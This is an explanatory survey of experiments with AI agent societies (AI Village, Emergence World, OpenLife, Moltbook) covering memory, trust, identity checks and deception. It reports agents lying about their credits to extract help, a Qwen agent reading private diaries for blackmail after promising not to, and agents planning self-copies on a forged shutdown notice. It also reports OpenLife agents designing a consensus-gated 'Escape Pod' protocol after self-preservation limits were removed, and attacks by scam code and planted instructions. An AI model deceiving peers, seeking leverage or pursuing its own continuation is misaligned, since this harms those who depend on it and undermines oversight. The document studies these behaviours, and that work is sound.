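After a technical failure, the agents voted out a member called Claude Code. The next day, a human administrator confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". That agent's later sessions would start from the accusation instead of the correction.

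The agents also voted out GPT-5 because of badly indented code. DeepSeek had converted the irregular spacing into the letters E and G and thought the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, might be a hidden signature. The group was not convinced by a real confession, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in the chat that it had rolled a one. Sonnet then denied having said so, and when Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first spotted it apologised for spreading unverified information.

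Fixed names let the group's members recognise one another, and a conclusive log let them verify what each had said, but they still gave way to a confident denial. The game required deception, so it probably produced more suspicion than ordinary work does. But quarrels also arose without saboteurs. When GPT struggled to reach the next level of a game the agents were testing, DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026).

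These agents treated one another differently depending on what they believed the others had done, but mostly within a single episode. Kozobarich describes no agent that chose collaborators based on their behavior in earlier weeks.

### Archives that nobody opens

The agents could make up for their weak memories by keeping good shared records, and they write many. But they don't show their onboarding guides to newcomers, they relearn lessons they have already written down, and nobody reads the histories they produce. They can also query the whole chat history with a search tool, but according to Kozobarich this has not made the record part of their working memory.

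In May 2026, AI Digest told the agents to spend a day improving their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had sent a colleague the same feedback twice. Opus 4.7's memory file contained a rule to check for messages it had already sent, but it had not checked. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a program that blocked duplicate messages. An agent could similarly fail to follow a rule to double-check an unreliable partner's claims unless something forced it to.

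Most agents moved their notes to GitHub and kept only a short file pointing to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its memory from about 18,000 words to 823. The agents also agreed on a common index format, and a scanner built by Opus 4.6 found more than 118 entries across ten collections of notes. Agents could now look up what others had written, but they had to open a second file to read their own notes.

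TerraLingua, a study that Kozobarich discusses, suggests that such archives help when agents build on them. Its agents lived in a simulated world where they could leave written records. Information became more stable, across agents and over time, when other agents read the records, changed them and combined them into something new. Records that nobody reused did little to create a collective memory. When the researchers encouraged agents to make more original records, output rose for a while, but the society became less stable because the agents spent less effort on finding their way around and gathering resources.

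However, rereading a false record can do more damage than ignoring it. The Village agents once offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. By the end, they were telling others that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

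### Towns that can die out

Agents in the Village lose little if they neglect one another, whereas agents in Emergence World can die. They need credits to maintain their energy, and without energy they disappear for good. They live in a town with a town hall, a library and a police station, and have over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting and working. Other tools let them steal, punch and set buildings on fire, although the rules forbid all three.

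Each agent can also remember its neighbors individually. According to the company's technical report, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), an agent has a log of events, a diary and a separate file on its relationships. For every other agent, this file records labels such as collaborator or rival, a level of trust and the two agents' recent dealings.

In the first study, published in May 2026, five towns started with the same ten roles, rules and resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The researchers checked suspected deceptions against the town's own data, such as its record of each agent's credits.

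| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | 0 |

SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that the Grok town died out within four days because its agents spent their time fighting instead of earning energy. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they did not work out how to earn energy and starved within a week. They cast no votes and declared about one relationship out of a possible 90. Avoiding crime was not enough to keep a group alive, and the Gemini town survived the two weeks despite all its crime.

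No town managed to replace lost members. The three survivors of the mixed town passed a proposal to create a fourth agent and published a letter welcoming it, but the agent never appeared.

The Claude town had no crimes but had more confirmed deceptions than any other town. In almost all of them, an agent told its neighbors that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. A neighbor that believed this gave up some of the credits that kept it running.

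Deals between agents seldom went through either. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes, one of which the recipient publicly renounced and refunded. They found no completed bribe, because the payment never arrived, the other agent voted the opposite way, or somebody returned the money.

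### Did the company change the agents?

Akkil and colleagues argue that the surrounding group influences how a model behaves. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when living among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude's two agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude town, which is too little evidence to show much. Shaastra writes that Claude agents stayed honest on their own and changed in mixed company. But the audit confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town and none by Claude agents in the mixed one.

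Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town. They had labeled each other as romantic partners and, according to SAN, reinforced each other's behavior. Akkil and colleagues infer from these figures that crime rates depend on the underlying model. But the third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three crimes, so the relationship between Flora and Mira may explain as much as their model does. Shaastra reports that one of two agents that had fallen in love later voted to delete itself.

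Akkil also told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads the same way. This differs from reciprocity, because the agent passes on what it received however the next agent has behaved, even if it has cheated others.

The published figures should not be taken too literally because they come from one representative run per town. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and got the same broad outcome each time, so the collapse of the Grok town is better supported than its count of 183 crimes. The behavior of a single couple in the mixed town is even weaker evidence. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is best. They also used cheaper models to save money and gave every town the same ten roles.

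### False messages from neighbors and from the town hall

The second study, published in September 2026, used newer models in eight towns. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that agents earned credits by stealing or by doing work that the community recognised in a vote. An agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours was permanently removed, so agents that did not steal depended on others recognising their work to survive.

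The Grok town, now running on Grok 4.3, again ended on its fourth day. Its agents had failed to cooperate and run out of energy, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, while the other towns lasted more than two weeks. The researchers launched their first planned attack on the fourth day, but given the 24-hour rule, the last agents had probably run out of energy before it could do much harm. Two versions of Grok failed in the same number of days, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the result. But both results come from one company's simulation, so they are weak evidence of how Grok agents would fare in a group with different rules.

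The first attack was a series of messages offering free credits. Some linked to a page of code, and one carried a resident's name. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the scam within minutes and the residents received a warning, but the same agent later copied the scammer's style to get money out of its neighbors. No town cleaned up after the attack. Three agents in the Mistral town saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation, where a later session could find it without the warning.

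On the tenth day, a forged notice from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down the towns. Every town reacted without checking first. The Gemini agents passed a constitutional amendment within 78 minutes and planned to copy themselves to a parallel world that did not exist. Only the DeepSeek town quickly established that no such law had passed, taking 2 hours and 45 minutes. But as in the Village, having the right answer on record was not enough. Over the next five days, the DeepSeek agents still treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the correction.

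Agents in some towns often talked about accountability. In the Mistral town, they used the phrase "ledger remembers who", meaning that misconduct would catch up with them, 4,927 times. But what agents said did not reliably predict what they did. When the researchers introduced a search tool that exposed private diaries, one Qwen agent said it would not read them, then read them six times, looking for secrets to use as blackmail. In the GPT-5.5 town, no agent read another's notes, and one resident offered two credits for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a vote.

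Outsiders would have trouble checking such records. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town. Emergence AI concludes that safeguards should be built into the system around the agents, so that an agent cannot run a stranger's code even if it tries. Qubit notes that the company sells services based on this idea, although the data are public.

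### Voting to remove a member

Emergence World gives its agents a stronger means of exclusion than the Village game did. In the May version, the agents at a town hall could permanently delete a member with 70% approval. Only another successful vote could create an agent, so a deleted agent could not escape exclusion by returning under a new name.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in the September study accepted false information from their peers without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their own. Barkley's account does not make clear whether the false information led to the vote. If it did, a dishonest member could have used the town's harshest penalty against an honest one, with no way to reverse the mistake. When Claude Code's fellow agents condemned it on equally poor evidence, it only lost a game.

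## OpenLife: agents that vouch for one another's memories

AI Village and Emergence World give each agent a name that nobody else in the group can use. On the open internet nobody guarantees names, and agents also meet strangers, some of them frauds. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) covers about the first twelve weeks of six agents placed in these conditions, from late March to mid-June 2026. In that time the agents developed a scheme for signing one another's memories.

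### Agents with a budget to live on

Masumori and colleagues in Japan work on artificial life, which involves building systems with some properties of living things. They gave their agents no task beyond keeping themselves going. Each agent has a memory, internet access and a starting budget of $600. Every call to its model costs money, and an agent that runs out counts as dead. The agents sami and uro use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, nyx uses Google's smaller Gemma 4, and an agent called me uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agents talk to one another and to the researchers on the chat service Discord. A seventh agent, kei, changes the code under human oversight.

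The researchers wanted survival to depend on what the agents did, but no agent earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. No agent earned money by itself until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. So the group lasted, like AI Village, because somebody kept paying for it.

### Starting again from a predecessor's notes

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at intervals and puts a few text files into each new session. Nothing else carries over from the last session. According to sami openlife's post *How I Rebuild My Identity Every 2 Hours*, the new instance reads SOUL.md, which describes who it is, then MEMORY.md, which holds long-term knowledge, and then the current day's notes. By day nine there were also files on the outside world, unfinished work and the remaining budget, according to sami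 openlife's *My Memory Architecture*.

Rebuilding from the diary costs money. In the first days, OpenClaw woke sami every five minutes, even at night. Each time, a new instance read the diary, found nothing to do and noted that it was going back to sleep. In one night, this happened more than 40 times and used $0.85 of the $1 daily budget (sami openlife, 2026, *$600 to Live*). After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami replaced the default text of SOUL.md, which described an excellent assistant, with a new text that ended with a greeting to the next instance.

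Before a session closes, the agent writes a handoff note for its successor. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) repeats an earlier description of this note as "a letter I wrote to a stranger". The writer selects what goes in, so the note is an edited version of the session, as samiopenlife put it in *My Continuity Is Not Testimonial. It Is Editorial*. A sentence such as "I tend to ask who guarantees the guarantor" passes on a fact about the agent without making the next instance ask that question, as *Stop Summarizing Dispositions* explains. These posts are good evidence of how the files work but poor evidence of what, if anything, it is like to be sami, because a language model can write fluently about an inner life whether or not it has one.

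OpenLife adds a larger store behind the notes. A program breaks the agent's records into short statements, and a language model judges how they are related. After ten weeks, sami's store had 2,690 connected statements and entities. Other programs prune the store, reweight the links and suggest edits to SOUL.md, so the memory keeps changing while the agent is idle.

### Learning whom to believe

Outsiders could easily steer the agents at first. Someone sent liv an API key in an unsolicited email, and liv ran a command with the key before checking who the sender was. When a stranger asked for a small game in a forum comment, sami built one. Neither mistake did serious harm.

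The agents then began to keep a trust level for each contact in memory and to check results instead of accepting claims, for example by looking at an account balance after someone reported a payment. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, it warned the others so they could avoid it.

The trust levels are a private record of past dealings, and the shared warning is a small reputation system. This system works without much protection against abuse because the group's six members know one another. In a larger group, a dishonest member could use it to slander a competitor. Masumori and colleagues describe these changes as individual episodes and don't measure whether the agents fell for fewer frauds afterward.

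### Is a person typing?

The agents' main concern was distinguishing autonomous agents from people who prompt a model by hand and pass off the output as an agent's own. An agent's record helps predict its future behavior only if the same system produces both. A person who can step in at any time could let an agent build a good reputation over months and then use it to commit fraud.

The others adopted sami's solution, a proof of life with three tiers. An agent must first pass an automated test without help, then show a continuous record of running on its own budget. Finally, it needs signatures from established agents that recognise it as a continuing peer.

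The test was presumably the one for entering theirspace, a site that sami and kei built for agents to write on. Applicants have to find the right web address and read numbers disguised with unusual characters. samiopenlife reports in *We Are Leaving Traces* that ne spent a while sending answers to the wrong address before it got in. Agents were also supposed to retake the test periodically and gain a higher trust score each time.

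Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, explain why such tests are hard to design. A password or key does not help, since a person, a simple script and an agent can all hold the same one. Many existing tests ask for calculations that a ten-line script can do. Xu and colleagues instead use three linked stories with a question about each, and the applicant has to submit each answer before a deadline. A person reads about 5 tokens (pieces of words) per second and types about 0.9. For a story of 500 tokens and an answer of 5, a person therefore needs at least

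500/5 + 0.35 + 5/0.9 ≈ 106 seconds,

where 0.35 seconds is the time for a single decision. A model can answer in a few seconds, so a deadline of 30 seconds shuts out anyone working unaided. It does not shut out a person whose tools meet every requirement, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody could have an agent take the test and then write all the messages personally. Repeating the test a hundred times would show only that an agent was available on a hundred occasions.

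### What timing reveals

The second tier, a continuous record of running, looks harder to fake. Sami has a public status page and a web address that returns the time of its last activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tested whether such timing can reveal human involvement among agents on the social network Moltbook, many of which also run on OpenClaw. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1.

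Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between.

The main support for this reading comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which suggests that people returned first. But regular accounts made up 47.9% of active accounts in the first days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li explains the first figure by saying that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to log them in, but explains the second by saying that they didn't have to wait. Timing also showed no relation to promotional content or to the owners' characteristics. Li concludes that these signals measure different things, but timing could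 also be a weak measure of human influence.

Regular posting around the clock shows that a machine is posting. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person, as *Autoreflection* (2026) points out, because an agent may also wake to answer a mention, retry a failed request or stop when somebody closes a laptop. OpenLife's agents would be especially easy to misjudge, since they can change their own waking schedule. Even an account that posts regularly may be doing what a person wants. On Moltbook, files written by the owners determine what agents believe and how they post, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).

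In *The Gap Between Checkable and Knowable*, samiopenlife describes the limit of even a perfect activity log: "The heartbeat proves I ran," but it does not prove what was running.

### How the agents sign a memory

Masumori and colleagues consider the third tier the hardest to forge. The agents could hardly have recognised one another by style. The researchers found that each agent's concerns became increasingly distinct over the weeks in what it wrote on its own, but the agents remained almost indistinguishable in conversation on Discord.

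The agents therefore built what they call a Web of Trust, a term from the email encryption program PGP, whose users sign one another's keys instead of relying on a central authority. Masumori and colleagues do not publish the agents' procedure or say how many signatures an agent needs. A scheme like this would work as follows.

1. A program puts sami's memory files in a fixed order and computes a single hash from them.
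2. Next, liv receives the files and the hash and repeats the calculation. If liv got only the hash, its signature would show that sami had presented a string of characters, but not what the memory contained.
3. A short statement then records sami's name and public key, the hash and the date, and liv signs it with its private key. Other peers do the same.
4. Weeks later, a reader obtains the files, computes their hash and compares it with the one in the statement. The reader also checks the signature against liv's public key.
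5. If both checks succeed, these are the files that liv saw on that date.

If an intruder changes one of sami's notes from "never run this contact's scripts" to "reliable contact", the hash no longer matches, and the next instance of sami can discover this before acting on the note. To hide the change, the intruder would also have to forge the statements its peers hold, which requires their private keys. A log on sami's own computer would offer less protection, because whoever controls an agent's memory may also control its logs (*MemMark*, 2026).

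Honest changes cause the same mismatch, so a signature from Monday does not cover Tuesday's notes. One solution is a chain in which the writer signs each entry and includes the hash of the previous one. *Signed Chains* explains that readers can then see whether the files changed, whether somebody tampered with the chain and whose key approved each change. A draft posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, proposes such logs for agents, with independent witnesses who countersign them.

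Trusting one server is simpler. In *SMSR* (2026), a server gives every memory entry a code calculated from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. The agent ignores entries without a valid code. Because a valid entry can still be harmful, the agent also answers a question several times, using a different random sample of its memory each time, and goes with the majority. This approach suits a company that runs its own agents, but outsiders would have to trust the company. Peer signatures spread that trust among several parties, as long as the peers are separate.

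### What a signed memory does not prove

Even when a signature is valid, a person may be typing for the agent. If somebody types instructions into sami's session and sami records the result, the peers will see an ordinary memory file and sign it. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* compares an AI account with a puppet whose operator promises not to pull the strings. The promise proves nothing while the operator can still pull them. The paper proposes putting the agent and its passwords inside protected hardware that its developers cannot easily enter. Without similar protection, peers can vouch only for what they received.

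The signature also does not show which model reads the memory. OpenLife deliberately keeps the self-descriptions in a form that any model can use. The researchers could move sami from Claude to Gemini, and every signature on its files would stay valid.

Copies are another problem. If somebody duplicates sami's files and private key on Monday, both copies can present the same memory with the same signatures. Their memories then diverge, so a peer that receives two different successors to Monday's memory can tell that something is wrong. But peers would notice only if both copies returned to the same peer or if peers compared records. A copy that used its signed memory once, to win a stranger's trust, would probably go undetected.

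Signatures also don't make a memory true. If the AI Village agents that recorded a charity's rejection as interest in their tool had collected signatures on that note, the signatures would have preserved the mistake and perhaps made it more convincing.

The group has also agreed on an "Escape Pod" protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after members confirm by consensus that the agent's host computer has died.

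### Six witnesses and one research team

An outsider has a more basic reason to doubt the signatures. One team runs all six agents, watches them and can halt any of them. It could presumably also get their private keys and sign anything in their names. To anyone who doesn't trust the team, five peer signatures are therefore little better as evidence than one. This is the Sybil problem again, although here nobody is hiding who runs the agents.

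The agents' other proofs of identity also depend on the researchers. In *I Have 12 Accounts and None of Them Are Mine*, sami openlife wrote that a person had set up all of its accounts by day nine and that their recovery emails went to Masumori. Researchers made repairs throughout the run and added programs and sensors, often because the agents asked for them. Masumori and colleagues regard this help as part of their method, since they wanted to see what such agents would need. But it means nobody can say how long the group would have lasted by itself.

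It is also unclear how independently the agents came up with these institutions. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed that clause and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterward, and the researchers think the new wording plausibly caused much of the increase. The interest in identity predates that change, since sami was already planning theirspace in early April. But sami had been instructed from the start to live freely, and by the third day it knew that it would be shut down when its money ran out. A model in that position could easily get the idea of proofs of life from the many stories about AI in its training data.

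The agents could also find out that they were the subject of a study, and several discussed the research. According to samiopenlife's *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself*, sami later co-authored a follow-up paper in which it was also a subject. The study had only six agents and no comparison group that went without signatures or kept the standard instructions. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, which is fair. It shows that agents running on models from three different developers can agree on a way to vouch for one another. The researchers did not test whether the six would notice an impostor with a stolen key or a copied memory.

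## Moltbook: a large open network with weak identity checks

The OpenLife agents knew who their peers were because one research team ran all six. On Moltbook, a message board for AI agents, the agents belong to thousands of strangers. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with topic boards called submolts, votes on posts, and a running score for each member called karma, but only agents are supposed to post. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents.

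### How agents joined and why they came back

To put an agent on Moltbook, its owner sent it a link to a file of instructions. The agent registered with a single request to the site, and the owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software OpenLife also uses. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Moltbook's instructions added a step to this checklist that required the agent to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow it, for example by checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post.

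Agents returned because a timer woke them, whether or not anyone had replied to them. Moltbook could change how all its agents behaved by editing one file. On 5 February it shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. Agents then posted much faster than others commented, and the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Moltbook's general advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

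Researchers disagree about whether the agents had memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents kept none between sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory among Moltbook's distinguishing features. Both may be partly right, because OpenClaw puts an agent's own notes into each new session. An agent could therefore remember another agent, but only if it had written something about it.

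### How many members there were

At the end of January, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who had found a way into its database, counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). Probably few owners had close to 88. Gal Nagli, a security researcher who worked on the Wiz investigation, said that he had registered 500,000 accounts with one OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If the total included his accounts, he held about a third of them.

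Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and only eight of these were linked to more than one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description.

There is also direct evidence that one party ran several accounts. Ning Li, whose method of judging agents by their posting rhythm was mentioned with OpenLife, found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in the sample. They often commented on the same posts within seconds of each other and made almost all their comments on a single day. Li concludes that one person ran all four, which would make this a Sybil attack.

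The count of members that did anything comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which uses posts and comments collected up to 6 October.

| Count | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, according to Moltbook | End of January | 1.5 million |
| Human owners in the database (Wiz) | End of January | 17,000 |
| X accounts linked to agents (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | To 9 March | 106,916 |
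| Registered agents, according to Moltbook | June | 2.9 million |
| Human-verified agents, according to Moltbook | June | 207,000 |
| Agents that had ever posted or commented (De Marzo and colleagues) | To 6 October | 184,909 |

### What the identity checks proved

The owner's confirming post on X showed only that somebody could get that X account to publish a certain text. An agent calling itself Grok, after the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, passed this check although xAI had not set it up. According to Scott Alexander's *Moltbook* in Astral Codex Ten, the person behind the agent admitted to using an exploit. Alexander suspects that it was enough to ask the real Grok account on X to write the confirming sentence.

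Moltbook also had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. Anyone with an agent's key, the secret string that served as its password, could post directly to the site under the agent's name.

For a few days, outsiders did not even need a key of their own. Moltbook's web pages contained a key to its database, which is normal for this kind of database if the site's owner sets rules for what each visitor can read and change. Schlicht, who said an AI had written all the code, had set no such rules. Within minutes, the Wiz researchers could read every agent's secret key, including those of the agents with the most karma. They also found 4,060 private conversations, some containing working credentials for other services.

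The flaw also let Wiz's researchers rewrite posts, which they tried once as a test. An attacker could have used it to hide instructions in a popular post for other agents to read when they next ran. Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January. Moltbook first stopped outsiders from reading the keys, but outsiders could still edit posts for about another hour. Wiz points out that the flaw casts doubt on all posts, votes and karma scores from before the repair.

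On 25 February, Moltbook began asking agents to solve a disguised arithmetic puzzle before a new post became visible. Over the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, and daily posts more than doubled. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it evidently did not keep spammers out.

### Many replies, few relationships

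Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. When a post received comments, the first typically came within a minute, but in 91.4% of these threads the post's author wrote nothing more.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often contact was mutual. Of about 1.15 million cases in which one agent had commented on another, the second agent had also commented on the first in only 3.3%. Ning Li found 1.1% in an earlier, smaller sample. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22% on Twitter, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, and following takes one click. They also cite 30% to 60% for other human communities.

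In 85.6% of threads, no comment received a reply. This figure is high partly because most threads were tiny and the researchers' software missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments and found that 13.2% had no replies to comments. Even these longer discussions had a median depth of only three levels. Depth grew with the number of comments to the power of 0.1, and width to the power of 1.1, so a thread with ten times as many comments was about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

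Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learned from how their posts were received, using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first two weeks. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. A program measured whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. The next posts were no closer than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Agents' later posts did not become more similar to posts they had commented on either.

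Two findings make the result on votes less conclusive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so many agents had little feedback to learn from. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites work in which agents did shift their content towards what others had upvoted.

Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents each day by how many comments they received, giving more weight to comments from popular agents. Few agents stayed among the leaders from day to day. Eudaemon_0, one of three agents Alexander had named as recognised influencers, received more comments than any other agent over the two weeks, but its 4,462 comments were only about one in 400 of the total.

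Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, five of those drew comments that mentioned an account or post, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed. The invented references are stronger evidence that the agents had no shared idea of who mattered than the lack of comments, since newcomers without karma often got no replies.

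Karma was not a reliable guide to which agents to trust. The agent with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had about 235,000 points but only four posts. An agent called Shellraiser collected 316,416 upvotes within days, which Alexander attributes to a trick by its owner to promote a cryptocurrency.

### Whose religions and manifestos?

In Moltbook's first week, agents announced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and planned a strike. Two of the religion's five tenets were that memory is sacred and that the heartbeat, OpenClaw's scheduled wake-up, is prayer. The owner of the agent that founded the religion said the agent had come up with it while he slept. Others suspected that people had scripted most of this activity.

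Alexander proposed testing whether posts have real causes and real effects, which avoids the question of whether an agent means what it writes. If an agent complains about having to build a cryptocurrency site, the test for causes is whether it is really building one. If a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test for effects is whether its followers stop using tools at work that day.

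Some Moltbook posts had real causes. In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander traced one agent's story to a tweet. Other Moltbook posts had no such basis. In one, an agent thanked another for ending its habit of debating software designs for weeks, though no agent of the time could have debated for that long.

Real effects were much rarer. The strike had three declared participants, who planned to switch to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March. Posts on Moltbook fell by about half around that date, but Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a new checklist, and changing models would not have reduced posting. A few agents accepted an offer of a dollar in cryptocurrency for reviewing a product, and at least one seems to have been paid. Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". Agents founded things and then abandoned them. Alexander attributed this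 to the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person four hours.

Owners clearly influenced some of the content. Alexander found four accounts of the prompts people had given their agents, and most of the prompts were variations on "go viral" or "be crazy". TechRadar cites a CNBC report that people appeared to direct each post. That claim is hard to reconcile with the speed and volume of the comments, and it conflicts with how the scheduled wake-ups work.

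Ning Li traced six of the most publicised themes to the first agent to post about each. None posted at regular intervals, and the founder of Crustafarianism was among the most irregular. Li takes this as a sign that people prompted the agents, though irregular timing is weak evidence of that. Li also sees the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding text as a sign of a human author, but language models can easily write such humour.

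A stronger finding comes from the site's 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every owner had to log in again. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14%. This fits Li's view that such posts depended on particular people, though the theme may also have become less popular.

Every agent on Moltbook was following a checklist that the site's staff could rewrite at any time, and one phrase that spread widely, "my human", came from Moltbook's own instructions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the site as an uninfluenced view of how agents form societies.

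*Welcome to Moltbook* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that a person may have staged any given post but that nearly all of the posts resemble things agents really do. Platformer similarly reports that several of the most popular screenshots were fake, while much of the site was probably machine-written. It seems most likely that agents wrote most of the text, owners and the platform suggested many of the themes, and hardly any of it led to lasting cooperation.

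The difference would still matter to another agent deciding whether to join an alliance, because if the founder's owner came up with the idea, the alliance lasts only as long as the owner stays interested.

### What remained by autumn

De Marzo and colleagues' data run to 6 October 2026 and contain about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Moltbook was still receiving roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but most of its members had left. About 124,000 agents, two thirds of all that ever took part, were active in the busiest week. By autumn, the weekly number had fallen to less than a tenth of that, and only a few dozen new agents a day were becoming active.

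The agents that stayed did not have longer conversations. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from the 15th of each month between February and August. Each month, most posts stopped receiving comments within hours and a few kept receiving them for days, in nearly the same proportions. Alexander had expected Moltbook to become more real as models became able to work on longer tasks. This pattern does not support his expectation so far, though nobody knows how many owners gave their agents newer models.

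In some ways, Moltbook resembled a human site. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded at about the rate it does on Twitter. One difference was that a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The similarities show that a site can have the overall statistics of a community even though its members hardly know one another.

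### Why constant talk did not produce stable groups

Moltbook's first failing was that it gave agents little chance of meeting repeatedly. In Ning Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened because one saw the other's new post in its feed, and only 0.8% began with one agent mentioning the other by name. Whether two agents met again depended mainly on the feed, and tens of thousands of agents were posting, so an agent that cheated a stranger could expect never to deal with that stranger again. Even a regular partner was likely to disappear, since 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments were silent in the last two days of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study. Some may have come back later, but the autumn figures suggest that most did not.

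Recognition worked better, because each agent's posts stayed linked to its handle, so other agents could look up a former partner. But profiles described agents poorly, since 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their self-description. As the Grok case shows, a famous name also did not prove who was behind an account.

Agents could use their own notes to remember one another, but few seem to have done so. The clearest exception is Eudaemon_0, which learned the Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off from the agent AI-Noon and then brought it up constantly. Alexander guesses that a messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's owner kept AI-Noon's words in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, the one clear case of lasting influence between agents depended on a memory that Moltbook did not provide. A public record of conduct might have helped the other agents, but karma reflected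 visibility and manipulation more than conduct.

A Moltbook post proved only that the sender had the agent's key, and during the security flaw it did not prove even that. Agents did not sign their posts with their own keys, so readers had to trust the site's database. Stronger credentials could have solved this problem.

Agents also rarely excluded anyone. Across 6.7 million comments, they cast 1,084 downvotes. When accounts called DonaldTrump and SamAltman posted spam under hundreds of posts, a few agents complained vaguely and did nothing effective. The platform was more effective: after it intervened, the four accounts that had written 32% of comments fell to 0.5% of activity. A banned spammer could still return under a new handle, which required only one request to the site and a new X account.

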